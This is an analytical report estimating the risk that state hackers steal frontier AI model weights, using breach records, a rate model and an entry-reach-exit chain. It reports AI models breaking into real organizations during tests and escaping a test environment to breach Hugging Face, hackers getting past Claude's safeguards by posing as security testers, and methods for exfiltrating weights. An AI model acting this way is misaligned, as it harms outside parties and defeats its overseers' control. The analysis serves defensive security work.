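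Several of the safeguards Anthropic lists address methods that intruders used in the record. Employees log in with hardware keys, and their devices run only approved software. Hourly re-authentication limits how long a thief can use a stolen cloud login. Anthropic also rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, so a copied token like those stolen from Okta should be useless on an intruder's own computer. The company has therefore applied some of the lessons Google learned from its breach without first suffering a similar one. These descriptions are Anthropic's own, though, and in the August version it withholds caveats on six of the ten listed controls without saying which six.

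Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends more for the industry than the company commits to doing itself. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends security against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. He also observes that nothing in the new policy is a firm commitment. The SL4 recommendation is therefore not evidence that any developer is close to that level.

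The other developers' frameworks also set out goals more than results. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and SL4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an exception among such policies because it accepts that models used only inside the company may need more protection than released ones. Protecting internal models matters because a developer's best model usually exists inside the company before outsiders can use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025, all of them voluntary.

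### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 appeared on December 4, 2026, and cited security reviews described by unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the report. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it publishes about its defenses to avoid helping attackers. RAND and OpenAI did not respond.

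An outside review can miss a company's secret defenses, and it can also miss weaknesses. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the developers' security practices, gave a similar judgment on the record. She told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Her view may draw on the same reviews, so it is not clearly independent.

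Anthropic's own documents provide better support for the newspaper's estimate. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales despite their similar names. SL3 should stop an insider who already has access, while ASL-3 excludes from its scope insiders with access to the systems that process weights. On that point Anthropic falls a little short of SL3 by its own description, which is roughly where the newspaper placed it. OpenAI has made no comparable statement to check against.

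None of this shows that frontier AI developers are less secure than the companies in the record. RAND's security levels describe how hard it is to steal model weights, and nobody has published a rating of Microsoft or Google on that scale for 2006 to 2025. Microsoft's protection of its signing keys in 2023 would surely not have met SL4. The RAND report gives good reason to believe that a capable state could breach a developer, but states also breached the companies in the record, so the base rate already accounts for that kind of vulnerability.

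Older assessments, even those informed by some inside knowledge, add little because the developers have since changed a great deal. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had found "pitiful" security at some leading labs after meeting insiders. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, argued in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the industry was "not yet there".

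Rosen thinks reaching a higher level of security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which would slow research. If so, a company in a close race has a reason to put these measures off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more.

### Two failures of detection

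The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

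On that account, the 2023 theft at OpenAI was not a state intrusion and doesn't belong in the count. But it shows that a private person could gain some access to OpenAI's systems, so a state probably could have too. The forum may have contained algorithmic secrets, so the theft is harder to dismiss as a loss of ordinary internal data.

OpenAI eventually detected this intrusion but failed to disclose it. Outsiders heard nothing for more than a year, and then only because people talked to a newspaper. OpenAI's attribution to a private individual deserves the same care as Cloudflare's attribution to a state, but for the opposite reason, because a company that blames an individual can more easily justify silence. OpenAI published no evidence for its attribution.

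In Anthropic's 2026 case, the intruders were the company's own models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The earliest breach was in April. Each model's task was to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the models connected to the internet. The models' instructions described everything around them as a simulation.

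Anthropic found the breaches only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 test records. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million records raised the number of affected tests to four, all built by the same partner.

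For about three months, Anthropic did not notice that its systems were attacking strangers over the internet, activity a security team might expect to spot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls this partly "a failure of operational security". No government was involved and nobody broke into Anthropic, but the incidents are still relevant to detection because an outside intruder who was trying to hide could have been harder to find.

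Anthropic had kept its records and could search months of activity once it knew what to look for, whereas Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how its key was stolen. But Anthropic's records covered what models did in tests, and would not necessarily capture a person using an employee's login.

The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, and two of the three organizations did not notice. Three cases are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but they are further reason to think that the public record leaves out many intrusions.

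### Whether AI-assisted hacking makes the old rate too low

Nearly all the intrusions counted in the record happened when people did the hacking by hand. If AI now lets states break into more companies, a rate based on intrusions from 2006 to 2025 will be too low for the years ahead.

AI could raise the number of serious attempts, the share that succeed, or both. The number of attempts is probably easier to raise, because a shortage of skilled people has limited how many operations a state can run.

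In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model since mid-September against about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. To get past the model's safeguards, the hackers pretended to be testing security for their targets. According to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that 80 to 90 percent of the work was automated and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. As many as four intrusions succeeded.

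Four successes out of thirty targets is about 13 percent. There is no matching figure for similar campaigns without AI, so this rate can't show whether AI made success more likely. A subheading in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* wrongly claims that the model "infiltrated 30 organizations", but the article itself reports only a few successes.

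Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. China's embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed it when the news broke. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure* collects other doubts. Anthropic published few of the technical details others would need to check its account, and AI companies can profit from businesses' fear of AI attacks. Critics also found it odd that a spy agency would send requests faster than any human could, since that attracts attention.

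The last objection is weak evidence against Anthropic's attribution, because a state can run easily detected operations alongside stealthy ones. But it suggests that early AI-driven campaigns might be easier to catch than the older intrusions in the record. If so, more of them will become public, and a rising count would partly reflect easier detection.

Later reports suggest that the practice has spread. In September 2026 Anthropic described a group that used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian officials and built a system that rewrote its malware until security software no longer recognized it. The group's methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind three of the four counted intrusions at Microsoft. Anthropic cautions in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases are the most notable ones it found, not typical misuse.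 Only one of them, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable class of models.

The New York Times reported on December 4, 2026 that hackers tied to China had probably broken into several US government networks using Artex, the AI tool that hackers also used against ConnectWise. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek summary of the article, lists the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Department of Agriculture and a system that the CIA and other intelligence agencies use to analyze information. US officials had suspected Chinese hackers early on, partly because of the tool, and had since become more confident.

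A Chinese engineer released the tool Artex in the summer of 2026 to help organizations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that Artex typically works by repeatedly trying to exploit known flaws that its targets have not fixed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that such tools were increasing the speed and scale of intrusions.

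It isn't clear how serious the breaches were. Officials and experts thought it was unusual for so many to succeed at once, but the hackers may not have got very far into the networks. Artex's method would do little against a company that fixes known flaws within days. It would do more against a company with forgotten systems, because a tool that tries everything will eventually find a machine that nobody updated. Huge companies like Microsoft tend to fail this way, and a fast-growing AI developer could develop the same problem.

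### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can run the same searches on their own systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations its Mythos model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do. A US official said that in one such test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's claim is narrower, because finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean that the model could exploit it.

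A frontier developer can use its newest model on its own networks before anyone else has access to it, an advantage Google did not have in 2009. The size of this advantage depends on how far the model is ahead of those available to attackers. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote in June 2026 that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, so attackers may already have something similar.

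Finding a flaw also helps the defender only after someone repairs it. Western officials have warned that hurried repairs could cause outages. Companies take that risk seriously, as Microsoft did when it stopped rotating its consumer keys. An attacker doesn't have to worry about causing outages and can use a flaw the day a model finds it.

AI defense also does little about several of the weaknesses in the record. A scan of Cloudflare's software would not have revealed that four exposed credentials still worked, unless someone had tested them. AI defense might well have found Microsoft's forgotten test account, however. The net effect of AI will vary more between companies than the old rate suggests, with careful companies becoming more secure and neglectful ones less so.

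Suppose AI triples the number of serious attempts on a company while better defense halves the share that succeed. The annual rate of intrusions would rise by half, from 0.057 to about 0.086, and the three-year chance would rise from 16 to 23 percent. If defense instead cut the success rate to a quarter of its old level, the annual rate would fall to about 0.043. Nobody has measured either effect. The old rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the evidence so far is stronger for more attempts than for a lower success rate.

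### Counting borrowed evidence at less than full weight

Someone who thinks the five companies are only a partial guide to an AI developer can still use their record but give it less weight. They choose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and multiply both the number of intrusions, k, and the number of company-years, T, by it. In the Poisson model, this changes the probability of the record from λ^k × exp(−λT) to λ^(wk) × exp(−λwT). Statisticians call the result a power prior.

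At a weight of 0.2, the five intrusions in 96 company-years count as 1 intrusion in 19.2. The mean rate is then (1 + 0.5)/19.2, or about 0.078 intrusions per company-year. The table shows how the estimate changes with the weight.

| Weight | Intrusions | Company-years | Mean yearly rate | Chance in three years | 95 percent range for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 96 | 0.057 | 16% | 6–29% |
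| 0.5 | 2.5 | 48 | 0.063 | 17% | 4–36% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19.2 | 0.078 | 21% | 2–52% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.104 | 27% | 1–68% |

It looks as if trusting the record less makes AI developers riskier. That is an artifact of the calculation. The formula can be split into two parts:

mean rate = k/T + 0.5/(wT)

The first part, 5/96 or 0.052, is the rate in the record, and the weight doesn't affect it. The second part comes from the 0.5 in the Jeffreys prior. At full weight it adds about 0.005. At a weight of 0.2 the record counts as only 19.2 company-years, so the second part adds 0.026, half the rate in the record, even though the calculation uses no information about AI developers.

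Other counts change in the same way. At a weight of 0.2, for instance, four intrusions in 85 company-years would become 0.8 in 17, with a mean rate of about 0.076 a year and a three-year chance of intrusion of about 20 percent.

The median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, rises much less, from 0.054 to 0.062. Another solution is to apply the weight to the added 0.5 as well. The mean then stays at 0.057 for every weight and only the range widens, which better represents trusting the evidence less. Anyone who believes that developers face a higher risk than the five companies should raise the rate for a stated reason, such as AI-assisted attacks, rather than through the discount.

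The developers' own record can then count in full. OpenAI and Anthropic together have ten company-years from 2021 to 2025 without a publicly known state intrusion. Adding these to the discounted record gives a rate of (1 + 0.5)/(19.2 + 10), or about 0.051 intrusions a year, and a 14 percent chance of an intrusion over three years. But OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet, so a year without news from a private company is weaker evidence that no intrusion occurred than a year without news from a listed one. If those ten years count for only half, the rate is 0.062 and the three-year chance is 17 percent.

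There is no formula for the weight. Google DeepMind should get a high weight because Google itself is in the record. The 0.2 for OpenAI and Anthropic is a judgment, and 0.1 or 0.5 would be about as easy to justify, given how they differ from the companies in the record in age, suppliers and value to states.

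## From a break-in to stolen model weights

A rate of state intrusions measures how often governments break into companies, whatever they do once inside. None of the five intrusions used to calculate the rate involved model weights, and nobody has publicly reported an intruder stealing the weights of a frontier model. To estimate the chance of weight theft, an analyst has to multiply the rate by the chance that an intruder who breaks in goes on to steal the weights.

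### Entry, reach and exit

An outside intruder who steals weights has to get in, gain access to the weights and send a copy out. The chance of a theft is therefore a product:

chance of weight theft = entry × reach × exit

- *Entry* is the chance that a state breaks into the developer within the period.
- *Reach* is the chance that an intruder who has broken in gains access to the weights.
- *Exit* is the chance that an intruder who has reached the weights gets a usable copy out of the developer's systems.

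Reach and exit are conditional, meaning each applies only to intruders who have completed the previous step. Someone who can break into a well-guarded company is more skilled than most hackers, so an exit figure based on what most hackers can do would be too low. The reach figure also has to account for intruders who came for something else, such as a spy agency that breaks in to read a research team's email and might never look for the weights.

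Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards divides attacks in much the same way. It lists four ways to get in, one way to widen access once inside, and one way to get data out. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about similar stages, and added that the intruder also has to stay undetected.

An attacker can run a stolen model only if the copy is complete and, if it is encrypted, they have the key. An attacker without the key might be able to decrypt the copy later, depending on the encryption. According to Gupta, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it once they could break the encryption.

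### Where the earlier cases stopped

In Operation Aurora, the intruders entered Google, reached source code and copied it out, completing every step needed to steal model weights, but with a different asset. Storm-0558 must have done the same with Microsoft's signing key, since it used the key from outside, though nobody knows how it reached the key. Midnight Blizzard copied email out of Microsoft and later reached some source code, but Microsoft has not said whether the group copied any of that code out. At Cloudflare, the intruder reached source code but could not get into the wider network.

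In two incidents at AI developers, nobody reached the weights. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, the hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 found no login details for other parts of the company, and the forum was separate from OpenAI's other internal systems. The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission could send the model requests but not copy it. The Next Web adds that the model was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, so unauthorized use can cause some of the same harm as a theft. But Anthropic could end that use by revoking access.

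The four famous cases cannot give a reliable percentage for how often intruders reach a core asset. Intruders did so in three of the four, if Cloudflare counts as the exception. Even if someone had picked these cases at random, a standard 95 percent interval for the true share would run from 19 to 99 percent. People remember them partly because the intruders got far, so the true share is probably lower than three in four. The assets also differ from model weights. Many engineers need source code every day, and a signing key is small enough to copy in an instant.

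### Two sets of assumptions

The first and last rows of the table are illustrations, not estimates. Their entry figures are loosely based on the public count of intrusions, which gives a chance of about 15 percent over three years, or about 27 percent if only half of all intrusions become public. The figures for reach and exit are invented. The three middle rows start from the lower setting and raise one factor at a time.

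| Assumptions | Entry in three years | Reach | Exit | Weight theft in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower setting | 15% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| Higher entry only | 27% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Higher reach only | 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Higher exit only | 15% | 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.0% |
| Higher setting | 27% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 13% |

In the lower setting, a developer's internal barriers stop three in four intruders and its controls on outgoing data stop half of the rest, which gives a result of about 2 percent. In the higher setting, most intruders find the weights and most of those get a copy out, which gives 13 percent. Allowing for more than one break-in during the three years would raise the higher result only to 14 percent.

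Halving any one factor halves the result, so the uncertainty in each factor and how far a developer can change it matter most. Between the two settings, reach grows by a factor of 2.4, entry by 1.8 and exit by 1.6. Reach therefore accounts for the largest part of the gap, but only because of the numbers chosen. Exit could be much lower than the values in the table. If a developer's controls stopped 19 of every 20 attempts to get a copy out, exit would be 0.05, and the chance of theft would be about 0.8 percent even with the higher entry and reach.

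Past intrusions provide evidence on how often state hackers get into a company's network. The only evidence on whether they could then reach the model weights and get them out is what developers publish about their defenses, so good evidence on either later step would improve the estimate of weight theft more than another count of past intrusions.

### How long a copy takes

Weights are much larger than a key or an email. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, and transferring it at 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours. The weights of Kimi K3, a large model that anyone may download, take up 1.5 terabytes according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and would take about 33 hours. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, expected a frontier model to reach 8 terabytes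 by December 2026. Transferring that much at the same speed would take a little over a week.

At 100 megabits per second, a signing key of a few hundred bytes transfers in a fraction of a millisecond. Storm-0558 took 60,000 emails from the State Department. Assuming an average of 100 kilobytes each, they would total 6 gigabytes and take eight minutes to transfer. A company can hardly notice either kind of theft from traffic volume alone.

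Size protects the weights only if the developer keeps the connection slow. Data centers have much faster links than 100 megabits a second, and at 10 gigabits a second a terabyte can be copied out in about 13 minutes. A patient thief can also spread the transfer out. Nevo cited an estimate that the SolarWinds intruders had undetected access for about 14 months. Over that time, copying a terabyte would require an average of only 0.2 megabits a second, far less than a video stream uses.

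### Limits on outgoing data

As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network, however skilled they are. The protection these limits give therefore doesn't depend on knowing how the intruder got in.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company expects the limits to become strict enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. Setting the limits also forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems.

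Limits on outbound data are hard to set mainly because the model's answers to customers have to leave too. Suppose a popular model writes a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes of legitimate traffic, four times the size of a 1-terabyte model, so a single company-wide limit would not stop a theft. Limits on each machine work better. If 1,000 servers share the work, each needs to send 4 gigabytes a day. A thief using one server's entire allowance would need 250 days to send out a terabyte, or five days with fifty servers.

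*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers so that the allowances can be smaller, since text compresses much better than weights do. In the strictest version, the most capable model sends out only short, bit-limited answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text. Customers would then lose direct access to the best model's writing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that thieves could also use compression, cutting the time needed to transfer stolen weights from months to days.

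A thief could also disguise stolen data as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends letting a message leave a server only if it matches an incoming request. The thief then needs accomplices who pose as customers, and the paper adds identity checks and monitoring to catch them.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. They also have to let the developer move its own weights, as Anthropic does when it deploys a model with another cloud company. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, so the protection depends on how well the least compliant partner follows that requirement.

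### Confidential computing and restricted access

*Confidential computing* protects data while a machine is using it. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and special hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area, after a check that the machine is running approved software. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine should see nothing useful. A hardware security module, the device that now holds Microsoft's signing keys, protects small secrets in a similar way, but it could not hold and run a large language model.

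Anthropic does not list confidential computing among the main measures in its ASL-3 report. Dean wrote that leading developers probably relied on Nvidia's version of it, but this was an assumption.

The method can be attacked in at least two ways. Someone who can change the approved software may be able to make it release the weights. Hardware can also leak information through its physical behavior, called a *side channel*. Nevo gave the example of a common type of encryption that multiplies and squares numbers. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who measures the power supply can break the encryption within minutes. He considers side channels a particular problem in cloud computing, where customers often share a server.

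Access restrictions are mainly meant to limit what intruders can reach once they have broken in. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the model weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Taking over one employee's account should therefore not be enough to get the weights.

But two dishonest employees could approve each other's requests, and the servers that run a model need constant access to its weights without anyone's approval. Old exceptions to security controls are another weakness. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic still planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's mailboxes through one such exception, a test application that had kept its old permissions.

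Restricted access also works only if the developer knows where every copy is. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a task force on SL5, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common. A copy on a laptop is outside the systems where the strictest limits apply.

### Persistent states, insiders and small secrets

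A critic can object that the chain allows only one attempt at each step, while a government that has decided to get the weights will try one route after another. Suppose each route has a one in four chance of reaching the weights, and the intruder can try four before anyone notices. If the attempts are independent, the chance of reaching the weights rises from 25 to 68 percent, and the chance of theft under the lower setting rises from about 2 to about 5 percent.

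States are also better equipped than other hackers to make repeated attempts. Nevo described Chinese regulations that require any researcher or organization with a presence in China to report newly found software flaws to the government, which passes them on to its hacking units. An attacker with dozens of flaws that defenders don't know about is less likely to get stuck partway through an attack.

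Repeated attempts are not fully independent, however, because a barrier that stopped the first may stop the next. Each attempt is also another chance to get caught. The objection therefore applies most to developers that detect intruders slowly. It also makes the lower setting a poor guide to a government that has made the weights one of its few top priorities, because figures for reaching the weights and getting them out that suit a routine operation would be too low for such a government.

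Insiders are a larger gap, because they don't need to break in. Dean assumed that in December 2024 about 1,000 people at a leading US developer could interact with weights in their daily research, and that about 0.5 percent of employees with access to sensitive information were leaking it to the other side. He based the second figure on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project, a wartime weapons program that is a distant comparison for a software company. In a January 2025 poll that he cites, ten people at a security workshop estimated a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 carefully chosen US researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. That implies about 0.36 percent per person if the cases are independent, which is close to Dean's figure, but ten guesses are weak support for it.

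An estimate of all weight theft therefore needs a separate term for insiders. A low probability of a break-in does not lower the risk from insiders, although limits on outgoing data and two-person approval still hinder them.

Algorithmic secrets are too small for size limits to protect. Thiergart pointed out that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights and puts the ratio at about a million, but his figures give two billion. He also thinks that about 1,000 employees could probably reproduce important secrets from memory. The probability that an intruder who reaches these secrets can get them out is close to 1, so a developer has to rely on keeping intruders out and limiting what each employee knows.

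### Published forecasts of weight theft

Dean's April 2025 forecast has China stealing the most advanced US model in early 2027. It is part of a scenario, so it describes one course of events in detail without giving a probability. Dean expected the leading US developer to be at about level 3.3 in December 2026, on a scale adapted from RAND's. That month, the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so if its sources were right, their security was slightly worse than he had forecast.

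He drew partly on a poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of these, 21 (78 percent) agreed that a state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 percent is not an estimate of the chance of theft, since someone who put that chance at 55 percent could have agreed.

The poll covers any US company over about five years, while the two settings above cover one developer over three years. Three developers over five years make fifteen developer-years, five times the exposure in those settings. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 9 percent under the lower setting and about 50 percent under the higher one. Most of the people polled therefore thought a theft at least as likely as the higher setting implies. People who attend an AI security workshop may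 worry about theft more than other security experts do, and the poll is two years old.

On May 9, 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 41 percent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose such a theft by the end of the year. For four developers over the remaining eight months, the two settings give about 2 and 11 percent, before allowing for the chance that the victim does not disclose the theft. The market also covers thefts by criminals and earlier thefts that a developer has yet to disclose, but these seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. One bet of 78 units of play money had just moved the price from 43 to 40 percent, so the price reflected the bets of few people. Two traders who bet against a theft estimated the chance at 18 and about 25 percent.

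According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On September 9, fourteen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 7 percent chance that the models would be confirmed by the end of the year to have also copied OpenAI's weights. Because this forecast is about theft by AI models, it is not evidence of how often states succeed.

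The closest match to the workshop poll is a Metaculus question on whether anyone will steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. It had only six forecasters in December 2024. The question would also resolve yes if an employee posted a model online, so even a well-supported forecast would overstate the chance of theft by a state.
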